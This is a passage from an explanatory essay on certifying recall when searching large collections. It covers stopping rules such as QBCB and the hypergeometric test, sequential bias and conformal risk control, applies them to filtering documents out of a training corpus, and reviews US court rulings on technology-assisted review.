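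If reviewers find many relevant documents at high precision and the precision then drops, they may have found nearly all of them, or they may have exhausted only the kinds the classifier has learned to recognize. Cormack and Grossman suggest that the reviewers have probably found the vast majority, which is a reasonable summary of their own tests. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam examined three medical topics on which the search stopped too early when they used their main curve. In all three, the last relevant documents came after long runs of irrelevant ones, which made the estimated number remaining too low. On one of the two Enron topics, most relevant documents appeared very early but others were scattered far down the ranking, and the search stopped at the first opportunity, after 2.5% of the collection.

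Starting separate loops from different seeds makes this failure less likely. A developer could run one loop for each kind of document and each major language, and examine each loop's gain curve separately. This only helps with kinds of target that someone has thought of.

Reading documents at random can turn up the others. Bron and colleagues' system combines several classifiers so that it can make capture-recapture estimates. It selects about a fifth of its documents at random, partly to reach areas that the classifiers miss. If reading stopped exactly when recall reached 95%, reviewers would have read 33% of the papers with this system and 22% with AutoTAR. Random reading is much less effective in a training corpus, where a few thousand random documents may well contain no targets.

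### Searching a training corpus

Few of these stopping rules are practical for a null set of 375 million documents. With curve fitting, as tested, reviewers could first stop after 2.5% of the collection, or 9.4 million documents. With the learned policy, they could first stop after 3.75 million. The budget method would let them stop after 375,000 documents if they had found 10,000 targets, but reviewing that many would take about 10,000 hours at the pace of the lawyers in the Redgrave study. AutoStop, which combines the search with weighted random sampling, needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and its memory use grows with the square of the collection's size. For 375 million documents it would need more than ten billion gigabytes, unless the developer split the corpus into small parts and searched each separately.

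The loop is easier to scale up, because a developer doesn't have to find every missed target by reading. Reviewers need only enough examples of each kind to retrain the filter, which can then remove the rest automatically. They can also search only a random subset of the null set. At an elusion of 1 in 10,000, a subset of 10 million documents contains about 1,000 targets, and scoring it repeatedly takes less than 3% of the computing needed for the whole null set. But a kind of target with only 40 documents in the null set would probably have just one or two in the subset, or none.

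S-CAL, which Cormack and Grossman designed for very large collections, further reduces how much reviewers have to read. As Stevenson and Bin-Hezam describe it, reviewers label only some of the documents in each batch, and that share shrinks as the search moves down the ranking. The labels are used to train the classifier and to estimate the total number of relevant documents.

The retrained filter removes more documents than anyone can read, so the developer checks a random sample of them. If too many in the sample are harmless, the developer has to raise the threshold or return to the active learning loop to find more examples of harmless text that resembles the target.

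The developer needs a new random sample to measure the retrained filter's recall. The targets that CAL finds are unsuitable because they are mainly ones that a classifier can recognise, and the filter may have trained on them. If the filter catches 990 of 1,000 such targets, its recall could still be below 99%. The misses in the original random sample are also unsuitable if the developer used them as seeds.

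## Stopping rules and thresholds with a guarantee

Heuristic stopping rules do not guarantee recall. A random sample of targets can guarantee it, both for a search and for a filter's threshold, but only if the developer decides how to use the sample before seeing the results. The most common way of using such a sample violates this condition.

### Stopping at the first good estimate

Suppose one team labels a random sample of the collection before a review begins. A second team then reviews the collection with continuous active learning, and after each batch someone checks what share of the targets in the sample the second team has found. The review ends the first time this share reaches the recall goal, which Lewis and colleagues call the Point Estimate Threshold (PET) rule. The rule is widely used, but they show that average recall at the stopping point is below the goal.

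Their example is a collection of N documents, all of them relevant, with a recall goal of 50%. The first team samples n documents, so the review stops when the second team reaches sampled document number n/2. The sampled documents divide the other N − n into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. By the stopping point, the second team has passed n/2 sampled documents and n/2 gaps, and has therefore read an average of

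n/2 + (n/2) × (N − n) / (n + 1) = (n/2) × (N + 1) / (n + 1)

documents. Dividing by N gives the expected recall:

(1/2) × (n / (n + 1)) × ((N + 1) / N)

This is less than 50% unless the sample includes the whole collection. In a large collection, it is 45.5% with a sample of 10 and 49.5% with a sample of 100.

The estimate rises only when the team finds a sampled target, and the rule ends the review right after such a rise, when the estimate is most likely to be too high. This is sequential bias, the overestimate that comes from repeating a test until it passes.

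A large sample makes the average error small, but a review can still miss its recall goal more than half the time. With 100 sampled targets and a goal of 95%, the PET rule stops the review once 95 of them have been found. Expected recall is then 95/101, or 94.1%, and true recall is below 95% in about 62% of reviews.

Some reviewers instead estimate the total number of targets at the start and stop when they have found that many. In an example from *When to stop reviewing* (2026), reviewers draw a random sample of 100 studies from a collection of 10,000. If five are relevant, they stop after finding 500. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how a similar rule performs when 500 of 20,000 documents are relevant, the first sample contains 1,000 documents and the goal is 95% recall. In 48% of cases, the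 review stops too early. In another 29%, the estimate is so high that the reviewers never reach it and read everything. The remaining 23% of reviews reach the goal and save work.

### Testing until something passes

Sequential bias also affects reviews that test the null set. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which reviewers search until a heuristic rule suggests stopping, then label a random sample of the unread documents. If the sample contains too many relevant documents, they add it to the training data, resume the search and test again. Dimm warns that accept-on-zero tests are biased in practice, and Lewis and colleagues cite Dimm's analysis of how these tests fail when repeated this way.

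The same thing can happen to a developer who retrains a filter after each failure. Suppose the filter's recall is just under 95% and retraining barely improves it. In a single test, the filter has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 targets in a random sample and being certified. But if the developer draws a new sample after each failure, the chance of passing is 22% within five tests and 50% within 14.

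Training the filter on the sample's misses and then reusing the sample is much worse, because the filter will probably catch them all the second time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a pass-or-fail test result carries information about where the misses are. A developer who redesigns the filter in response to that result can no longer certify it with the same labels.

### Choosing the stopping point in advance

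Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by deciding beforehand which sampled target will end the review. If the reviewers eventually read the whole collection, every target would have a position in the order of discovery. The review reaches 80% recall at the 80% quantile of this order, and statisticians know how to estimate a quantile from a random sample.

The simpler of their two rules, the Quantile Point Estimate Threshold (QPET) rule, uses a standard estimate of that point. With r sampled targets and a recall goal of t, it calculates

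h = (r − 1) × t + 1

and stops at sampled target number h, rounded up. For ten targets and a goal of 80%, h is 8.2, so the review continues to the ninth. QPET never requires more than one sampled target beyond the PET rule. It removes most of the bias, but recall will still be below the goal in many reviews.

The Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB) rule limits how often that happens. A randomly sampled target has a probability t of being in the first share t of the order of discovery. The number of sampled targets in that part therefore follows a binomial distribution, the same one as the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. A review that stops at sampled target number j stops too early only if at least j of the r targets are in that part. For 95% confidence, the rule uses the smallest j for which

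sum over k from 0 to j − 1 of C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

The left side is the probability that fewer than j sampled targets are in the first share t. With 100 sampled targets and a goal of 95%, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Stops at sampled target | Average recall | Reviews that fall short of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 95 | 94.1% | 62% |
| QPET | 96 | 95.0% | 44% |
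| QBCB | 99 | 98.0% | 3.7% |

The reviewers can check their progress as often as they like, because j doesn't depend on what they see. But they must not use the sample to train the search software, or it would find the sampled targets sooner than similar targets outside the sample.

Solving the condition for different sample sizes gives these stopping points at 95% confidence:

| Recall goal | Sampled targets (r) | Stop at number (j) | Average recall when the review stops |
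|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 80% | 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 80% | 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 95% | 59 | 59 | 98.3% |
| 95% | 93 | 92 | 97.9% |
| 95% | 124 | 122 | 97.6% |

The sample sizes for 95% are the same as for certifying a finished filter, because the binomial calculation behind them is the same.

### Why a larger sample can cost less

Every row of the table gives the same guarantee, but with a small sample the review usually continues well past its recall goal. This can mean reviewing many more documents, since the last few targets are often far apart. Overshooting also has a different value in court, where, as Lewis and colleagues remark, a litigant who must hand over 80% of the relevant documents gains nothing by handing over 90%.

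They tested the QBCB rule, with a recall goal of 80%, on about 161,000 Reuters articles, using nine categories that ranged from rare to common and from easy to hard. For each category and sample size, they drew 100 random samples and counted the documents labelled in each resulting review, including the sample. In one category of medium frequency and difficulty, the longest of the 100 reviews required 14 times as many labelled documents with 14 sampled targets as with 30. In a common but difficult category, one review with 14 sampled targets continued through 94% of the collection, and a sample of 129 minimized the number of labelled documents in the worst case.

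The exception was a category of articles about Algeria, where the smallest sample required the least reviewing overall. Only one article in 410 belonged to this category, so sampling each additional target meant reviewing many more articles. The search also found every relevant article within 6,400 documents, which limited the extra reviewing caused by overshooting.

Slightly larger samples can also be worse. With a recall goal of 80%, a sample of 14 targets allows no misses and a sample of 22 allows one. A sample of 21 still allows none, so reviewers have to find seven more targets than with 14 for the same guarantee, which took more reviewing in most categories. For a 95% goal, the equivalent sizes to avoid are 60 to 92.

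Cormack and Grossman had already proposed the Target rule, which uses a small fixed sample. Reviewers read random documents until they have ten relevant ones, start a new search that does not use those labels, and stop when they have found all ten again. If the search had reached less than 70% recall, the chance of having found all ten would be below 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Lewis and colleagues show that this is the QBCB rule with r and j both equal to 10, and that nine relevant documents would be enough for a 70% goal, while ten support a goal of just over 74%. Bron and colleagues classify the Target rule as a heuristic, which seems wrong because its guarantee follows from the sampling alone.

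Fletcher and Stevenson tested the Target rule on medical studies, using samples of only three and five relevant documents. These samples guarantee recall of 37% and 55% at the 95% confidence level, but average recall was 99.9% with both. Reviewers could skip 49% of the documents with a sample of three but only 33% with a sample of five, probably because finding two more relevant documents at random took a lot of extra reading.

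A rule that allows no misses is also very sensitive to labelling errors. If the first team wrongly marks one harmless document as a target, the classifier may rank it near the bottom, and the reviewers would then have to read almost everything before they could stop.

### The hypergeometric test

The QBCB rule requires a sample of targets before the search begins. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method, reviewers wait until the search seems nearly finished, then read documents chosen at random from those that remain. After each document, they test whether they can rule out a recall below the goal.

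Suppose they found a relevant documents during the search and have found k more among n random ones. If recall were still below the goal t, the number of relevant documents left when the random reading began must have been at least

K = (a + k) / t − a + 1, rounded down

The reviewers then use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, to calculate the probability of finding k or fewer relevant documents in n random draws if K of the N remaining documents were relevant. They stop if this probability is below 5%.

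The test requires the most reading when relevant documents are rare. In one of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's collections, a search had found 45 of 47 relevant papers, so it had reached 95% recall, and 5,029 papers remained. To confirm this, the reviewers had to rule out that three or more of the remaining papers were relevant. Even if they found no more relevant papers, they would have to read about 3,200 of them. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 or more relevant papers among 3,369, which would require reading only about 700.

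In a second version, the reviewers treat documents they have already read in ranked order as if they were a random sample, instead of reading more at random. They try every possible starting point for this sample and use the one that gives the lowest probability.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran both versions 100 times on each of 21 collections, with a recall goal of 95% and a confidence level of 95%:

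| Rule | Runs that missed the goal | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Random version | 3.29% | 15% |
| Ranked version | 0.95% | 17% |
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% |

Researchers disagree about whether this test provides a guarantee. The reviewers repeat it after every document, which is how sequential bias usually arises. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not treat this problem formally, but argue from their results that it matters little in practice. In a million simulated samples across six scenarios, the random version stopped too early 4.8% to 5.2% of the time. A year later, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the Target rule was the only valid certification rule before their own, but they mention the hypergeometric test without analysing it separately. Bron and colleagues list the hypergeometric test among the rules with a formal guarantee.

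The simulations suggest that the random version's error rate stays near 5%, though they don't prove this for every collection. The ranked version has a more serious weakness, which is that it is conservative only if the documents the reviewers have just read are at least as likely to be relevant as those they haven't reached. This was apparently true in the 21 collections, but it is false when the classifier fails to recognize some kind of relevant document.

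In the earlier example, the null set contains 400 protocols and 300 forum posts. If the forum posts are all near the bottom of the ranking, the reviewers find the 400 protocols, read about 12,000 more documents without finding anything, and stop with 57% recall. The random version would not stop there, because 12,000 random documents from the remainder would contain about 38 of the forum posts.

Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, later proposed a stricter standard. At a 95% confidence level, a rule should stop too early in no more than 5% of trials for every combination of collection, classifier and recall goal, apart from random variation in the trials. An average of 3.29% over 21 collections doesn't show that a rule meets this standard, because the rule could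 fail often in one collection and almost never in the others. They also note that independent and comprehensive assessments of stopping rules are missing.

### Setting a filter's threshold

Lewis and colleagues suggest that their rules can also set a cutoff in a ranking produced by a classifier. For a training filter, the corpus in order of score takes the place of the order in which reviewers find documents. The developer would proceed as follows:

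1. Finish training the classifier, and fix the corpus, the target definition and the labelling procedure.
2. Choose the recall goal, the confidence level and the number of sampled targets, r, and calculate j.
3. Draw random documents from the whole corpus and have people label them, without seeing the scores, until they have found r targets.
4. Rank these targets by score, set the threshold at the score of number j, and remove every document with that score or higher.

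The filter then has at least the chosen recall with the chosen confidence. The developer does not need a second sample, because they used the first one only to find the score at a rank that was already fixed.

Here is an invented example with 124 sampled targets and a goal of 95%, where j is 122. The table lists the four lowest-scoring targets.

| Sampled target, by score | Score | Share of the corpus with this score or higher |
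|---|---|---|
| 121 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 122 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 123 | 0.01 | 15% |
| 124 | 0.0004 | 70% |

The developer sets the threshold at 0.05 and removes 6% of the corpus. With a sample of only 59 targets, the threshold has to be the lowest score in the sample. A random 59 of these 124 targets would include the lowest-scoring one 48% of the time, and the developer would then have to remove 70% of the corpus. When a filter overshoots its recall goal, the developer loses harmless training text instead of reviewers' time. But if one document in 10,000 is a target, increasing the sample from 59 targets to 93 takes about 340,000 more labels.

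In a two-stage filter, the documents that the keyword list clears have no classifier score, so the developer should rank them below all the others. If the list cleared three or more of the 124 sampled targets, no classifier threshold can give the required guarantee. The developer then has to broaden the keyword list and start again with a new sample.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a similar procedure differently. They order the filters from broadest to narrowest, so that each removes only part of what the previous one removes. The developer tests them in that order until one fails, and keeps the last that passed. Each test can use the full 5% error allowance, however many tests there are, because a false certificate requires the first inadequate filter in the sequence to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. Their proof covers limits on the amount of missed material, but the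 argument also works for recall. With a single score, the procedure gives the same threshold as the QBCB rule.

The order of testing is essential because a developer who starts with the narrowest filter and tests broader ones until one passes gives every inadequate filter a chance to pass by luck.

The shortcut also doesn't apply to filters that aren't nested this way, such as five different classifiers. If the developer sets a threshold for each from the same sample and picks the classifier that removes the least text, it may be the one whose hardest targets happened to be missing from the sample. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer could set each of the five thresholds at 99% confidence, or use separate labels to choose the classifier and use the certification sample only for the chosen one.

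### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control is a popular method that looks very similar but makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n labelled examples and a loss for each, which must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. If B is the largest possible loss and α is the acceptable average loss, they choose the least cautious setting for which

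(n / (n + 1)) × (average loss in the sample) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a filter, each example is a sampled target, with a loss of 1 if the filter misses it and 0 otherwise. The condition becomes

(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − recall goal

For a goal of 95%, a sample of 19 targets with no misses is enough, because 1/20 is 5%. The QBCB rule needs 59.

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee, which is that recall averages at least 95% over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 19 targets, recall is below 95% for 38% of those samples. Sampling more targets makes large shortfalls less likely but doesn't make shortfalls rare. With 100 targets, the method allows four misses, and recall is below 95% for 44% of samples, exactly as with QPET.

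Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. In one, they used 1,000 labelled medical images to adjust a tumour-marking model so that it would miss at most 10% of tumour pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The method met its target on average, but if the results were spread roughly evenly around the average, more than 40% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%.

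An average guarantee suits a developer who recalibrates a filter every week and cares about total misses over a year. A recall certificate covers one filter and one corpus, so it needs the stricter guarantee.

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this assumption may fail in practice. It holds for a uniform random sample from the corpus but not for a test set of rewritten papers, and using such a test set would invalidate the QBCB rule too.

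Recall with a single threshold meets the requirement that the loss never increases, because lowering the threshold cannot make the filter miss more. Precision and F1 can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail by almost any amount for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that with m possible settings and n examples, the excess loss is at most of the order of √(log(m) / n). For 100 settings and 1,000 examples, that is about seven percentage points, which would be far too large an error for a 95% goal, though the exact limit also depends on a constant.

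A filter with two adjustable settings, such as the number of keywords and the classifier threshold, has no single order from cautious to permissive. *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for errors, had a similar problem with omissions. It used conformal risk control for invented content, which had one threshold, but for omissions it tested pairs of settings in a fixed order. A developer could do the same with a filter by listing pairs in advance, from most to least cautious, and testing them in that order until one fails.

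### How to test again

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe drawing a new sample for each retrained filter as the simplest valid approach. Each test is then valid for its filter, but every attempt still has its own 5% risk of a false certificate, which is why the inadequate filter in the earlier example had a 50% chance of passing within 14 tests.

To limit the overall risk, the developer can also divide the 5% among a planned number of tests. If no misses are allowed, each test needs this many sampled targets:

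| Planned tests | Error allowed per test | Targets per test for 95% recall | Targets per test for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 72 | 368 |
| 5 | 1% | 90 | 459 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 104 | 528 |

Planning for ten tests instead of one makes each sample less than twice as large, and the developer can stop as soon as the filter passes one. The shares can also be unequal. A developer who expects to pass the first time could assign 4% to the first test, which would then take 63 targets, and keep 1% for a second test, which would take 90.

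Someone who can't predict how many attempts they will need could halve the allowance each time, to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, and each new test for 95% recall needs only 13 or 14 more targets than the last.

If the filter hasn't changed, the developer can keep the old labels and add to them, provided the plan allowed for this. For example, the plan might be to certify 95% recall if the filter removes all of the first 72 sampled targets, and otherwise to extend the sample to 231 and allow five misses in total. Each stage has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a filter with less than 95% recall, so the overall risk is at most 5%. Dimm proposes a more refined multi-stage test for e-discovery, in which the amount of reading depends on the recall the search achieved. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also mention anytime-valid confidence sequences, bounds that remain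 valid however often the developer checks them but are usually wider than those from a fixed-size sample.

These plans can protect only readers who know about them. A developer who fails four tests and publishes only the fifth may present a certificate that looks identical to one from a single test. Reporting is poor even in medical and environmental research, where reviews normally follow published protocols. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found that of 96 reviews in which software excluded records automatically, 57 did not state the stopping rule. A developer should therefore record the testing plan with an outside party before anyone looks at the first sample, and report every attempt, including the failures.

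## What courts have accepted as proof

When the two sides in an American lawsuit disagree about whether a search found enough documents, a judge decides. No court appears to have fixed a minimum recall for all cases, and none of the rulings below depends on a confidence bound. Judges ask whether the search was reasonable, and they disagree about which documents a party must sample to show that it was.

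### Reasonable but not perfect

Two of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set the standard in federal courts. Rule 26(b)(1) entitles a party to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as a lawyer's advice to a client usually is. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden of finding it outweighs the likely benefit. The last two factors usually matter most, according to a 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* by Philip Favro, an outside expert whom the court appointed as special master to handle particular disputes.

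Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before responding to a request for documents, and to sign the response. Judges have read its wording differently. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck points out that "complete and correct" applies only to the information each side must volunteer at the start of a case. A separate clause requires responses to requests to be neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. Peck adds that no lawyer with three million emails to search could honestly certify that the result was complete. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston nevertheless relied on the "complete and correct" wording in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a dispute over requested documents in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Peck's reading fits the text better, but the difference had little effect, because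 both judges approved random sampling and neither demanded perfection.

The party that holds the documents chooses how to search them, as long as its method is reasonable. James C. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, adds that a party using technology-assisted review (TAR) on hundreds of thousands of documents must check the result. The law therefore requires some evidence of completeness, but the parties argue in each case over how much is enough.

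### How much recall is enough

In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia case from 2012, the searching party proposed a figure itself. Three aircraft hangars had collapsed in a snowstorm, and Landow, which was defending the resulting claims under Virginia's similar rules, estimated that it had more than two million documents. In Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, its lawyers proposed to use TAR and to stop once sampling showed a recall of at least 75%. They defended this figure by comparing TAR with the alternatives:

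| Method | Expected recall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | about 60% | 20,000 hours and $2 million |
| Keyword search | about 20% | less than reading everything |
| TAR | 75% or more | about a hundredth of reading everything |

The recall figures came from published experiments, including Blair and Maron's, not from Landow's own documents. According to the law firm White & Case, the opponents replied that 75% was too low because Landow had to produce all the responsive documents that a reasonable inquiry would find. The opponents did not address the lower recall of the other methods.

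Judge James Chamblin let Landow use predictive coding but did not rule that 75% recall was enough. K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding* reproduces his one-paragraph order, which gives no recall figure or reasons and lets the opponents challenge the completeness of the production later.

The search did better than Landow had promised, if press reports are right. eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* relays reports that the software picked out 173,000 of 1.3 million documents. In a sample of 400 of these, about 80% were relevant, compared with possibly 2.9% in a sample of the rest. These rates imply that the software found about 138,000 relevant documents and missed about 33,000, a recall of 81%. The reports don't give the size of the second sample, so nobody can calculate a confidence bound from them.

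Peck had approved TAR two months before Chamblin did, in *Da Silva Moore*, a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL. He believed this was the first such ruling by any court. MSL wanted to produce only the 40,000 documents that its software ranked highest, a number it chose because reviewing them at $5 each would cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and said the cutoff had to depend on the results, since a budget fixed in advance might leave out many important documents.

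Under the protocol that Peck accepted, MSL would train the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, then read a random sample of 2,399 documents from those the software had rejected. MSL would show the plaintiffs everything it read except privileged documents. The plaintiffs objected that the protocol didn't state how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the search was considered a failure. They argued that without such a limit, the court was only postponing the dispute.

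Peck declined to set a pass mark in advance. A single "hot" document in the sample might justify retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not. This makes sense in a lawsuit, where a judge can look at the missed documents and decide what to do next, but it left the test with no defined error rate. The plaintiffs appealed to District Judge Andrew Carter, who upheld the ruling and wrote that "there simply is no review tool that guarantees perfection" (Reed Smith, 2012).

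Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, Peck (2015) approved a more detailed protocol that two mining companies had negotiated. After training the software, each side had to disclose its estimated recall and precision, with margins of error. It then had to sample the documents that the software had classified as irrelevant and disclose the recall that this sample implied. The protocol set no minimum for any of these figures.

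Peck also wrote that courts should not demand more of TAR than of keyword searches or human reviewers, because a stricter test would discourage parties from using the better method. This is a sound reason to hold all methods to the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is high enough, and parties who search with keywords often measure nothing.

Rio Tinto's plan shows how loose a pass mark can be. Its lawyers told the court that they would sample the documents coded as irrelevant and stop if the share of wrong codes was "within the margin of error". Otherwise they would do more training and test again. If the margin was two percentage points, as in the protocol's definition of a valid sample, a million documents coded as irrelevant could include 20,000 relevant ones and still pass. Repeating the test until it passed would also introduce sequential bias.

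Recall of 70% to 80% has since become a common expectation. Francis notes that the parties in *Diisocyanates* generally agreed that courts often consider this range reasonable. But judges have treated it as a guide and decide most disputes about it on other grounds. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked a court to raise the recall in Uber's TAR protocol from 75% to 85%. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026), Judge Hixson refused because Uber had only 11 days left to finish its production. His ruling doesn't settle whether 75% would have been enough if the Commission had asked earlier.

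### Which documents a party must sample

A recall figure depends on which documents the sample covers. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, issued one of the most thorough protocols, together with Maura Grossman, who was the special master. It required a party that used TAR to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had marked relevant
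- 500 documents that a human reviewer had marked not relevant
- 2,000 documents that nobody had read because the software ranked them too low

A party that used only human reviewers drew 500 documents from the first group and 2,500 from the second. A lawyer who knew the case judged all 3,000 together, without seeing which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it. The party multiplied the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of that group, and calculated recall from the resulting totals. It had to give its opponents the result for every sampled document, and copies of any relevant, unprivileged ones it had missed.

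This design corrects for both kinds of reviewer error, which an elusion test leaves out. The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review but "not the sole indicator" of one. A review could fail with higher recall if the missed documents were new and important, or pass with slightly lower recall if they were marginal or duplicated what the party had already produced.

Gilbert's order does not require a confidence interval, but its samples are large enough to give a useful one when relevant documents are common. Suppose reviewers mark 100,000 documents relevant, reject 200,000 and leave 700,000 unread. If the three samples contain 450, 10 and 60 relevant documents, the reviewers found about 90,000 relevant documents and missed about 25,000. The estimated recall is 78%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 74% to 82%.

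The protocol has one large gap because it assumes that the collection was already complete. It defines the collection as the documents left after the parties had applied keywords and other criteria, so a relevant document without any of the keywords could never lower the measured recall.

Seven months later, *City of Rockford* dealt with those documents. Several plaintiffs accused the drug company Mallinckrodt of using illegal means to raise the price of Acthar, a medicine for infants with a rare seizure disorder. Both sides had agreed to search with keywords. The plaintiffs also wanted each side to read a random sample of the documents that contained none of the keywords, large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Mallinckrodt proposed instead that the plaintiffs raise the issue later if they had reason to believe some category of document was missing.

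Johnston ordered the sample. He reasoned that parties routinely sample the documents TAR excludes, and that Mallinckrodt had given no reason why keyword users couldn't do the same. Mallinckrodt had complained about the expense but offered no evidence of it, while the potential damages were large enough to threaten the company. Johnston set no pass mark. The parties were to hand over any relevant documents they found in the sample and then discuss whether to search further, and he might consider making the plaintiffs pay for part of any further search.

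The order also quotes, with apparent approval, a commentator who considered a search reasonable because less than 5% of its null set was potentially relevant. That percentage measures elusion, and a search with 5% elusion may have missed most of the relevant documents.

In *Diisocyanates*, the two sides disagreed about the stopping rule and the samples. The plaintiffs accused several chemical companies of conspiring to raise the prices of ingredients for polyurethane foam. The companies had collected more than ten million documents and planned to narrow them with keywords first, then apply continuous active learning to what remained.

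The companies proposed to estimate the number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and to pause the review after finding 70% of that number. They would then run an elusion test and resume the review if the test showed recall below 70%. Francis gives the example of a collection of 100,000 documents. If 72 of 2,400 sampled documents are relevant, the estimated total is 3,000, and the review pauses at 2,100. If 5% of the 30,000 unread documents then turn out to be relevant, 1,500 are still missing, and recall is 58%.

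The initial sample in this example gives only a rough estimate of recall. It contained 72 relevant documents out of 2,400, so the 95% interval for the total number of relevant documents runs from about 2,360 to 3,760. A review that stops after finding 2,100 relevant documents could therefore have a recall anywhere between 56% and 89%.

The plaintiffs wanted each company to continue until two successive batches contained no more than 5% to 10% relevant documents, none of them new and more than marginally important. An expert would then judge a blind sample of 5,000 documents, which would include some that the keywords had excluded. The proposals and orders compare as follows:

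| | Marked relevant | Rejected by reviewers | Ranked too low to read | Excluded by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Broiler Chicken*, order | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | none |
| *City of Rockford*, order | none | none | TAR not used | about 2,400 |
| *Diisocyanates*, companies' proposal | none | none | about 2,400 | none |
| *Diisocyanates*, plaintiffs' proposal | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Francis recommended that the court reject both proposals. The companies' main error was measuring recall only for the TAR stage. Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, gave the example of a collection with 100,000 relevant documents. The keywords let 70,000 of them through, and TAR finds 49,000 of those. The company would report a recall of 70%, although it had found only 49% of the relevant documents. Francis called it "plainly unreasonable" to calculate recall this way unless the parties had agreed to it.

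He also faulted the companies for ignoring what the last batches contained. If those batches held only routine invoices, there would be little reason to continue, while important documents would justify reading more. This check is sensible, but neither it nor a flat gain curve can show that the classifier has overlooked an entire kind of document.

The plaintiffs' proposal failed because it required more than the law does. Francis considered fixed percentages for the last batches arbitrary, and thought courts had generally not required parties to include reviewers' mistakes in the recall figure. He suggested that a court could instead raise the acceptable figure, for example from 70% to 72% or 75%. That allowance now looks far too small, because when researchers later compared elusion tests with broader ones in the Irish insurance case, the estimates that left out reviewers' mistakes were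 16 to 36 points higher.

A federal court in Washington took a narrower view in August 2026, in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*. The plaintiffs accuse companies that administer legal settlements of taking kickbacks from banks. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that Judge John Bates sided with the plaintiffs in July on several points, including transparency about TAR. The remaining dispute was over how each side should validate its production. The lawyer Michael Berman quotes the August ruling at length in *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied*.

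Both sides accepted that they must sample the documents they had coded as not relevant. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of the documents coded as relevant and of those excluded before the review began. The court refused the request for samples of the relevant documents because checking what a party intends to hand over can't reveal that other documents are missing, only that the party is producing too much, which the rules do not forbid.

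Recall can't be calculated without knowing how many of the documents marked as relevant actually are. Suppose a party marks 10,000 documents as relevant and a sample suggests that it missed 2,500 relevant ones. Its recall is 80% if all 10,000 are relevant and 67% if only half are. A party could therefore raise its apparent recall by marking more irrelevant documents as relevant.

The court refused the second request because the parties had already agreed to test the excluded documents before starting the review. The plaintiffs argued that a later check would test the whole process, including the reviewers' decisions. The court replied that those decisions could not affect documents the reviewers never received, though it acknowledged that other courts were divided on the point. The reasoning seems right if the early test was good enough and the definition of relevance stayed the same. The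 results of both tests would still have to be combined into a single recall figure to avoid repeating the error in Grossman's example.

### Which measure and what margin

Parties often argue about confidence levels and margins of error before agreeing on which measure they apply to. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors over the use of their books to train the company's models, the two sides disagreed about whether to validate searches by recall or by elusion. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs also wanted a sample that gave 98% confidence with a margin of two points, while OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five.

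Magistrate Judge Robert Illman adopted neither proposal in July 2024. He required each side to disclose its keywords, its validation method and how it had chosen its confidence level. Each side also had to disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of all relevant documents in the collection that its whole process had identified. The opposing side could ask reasonable questions about these disclosures but had no say in the choice of keywords, because Illman expected that giving it one would cause too many delays.

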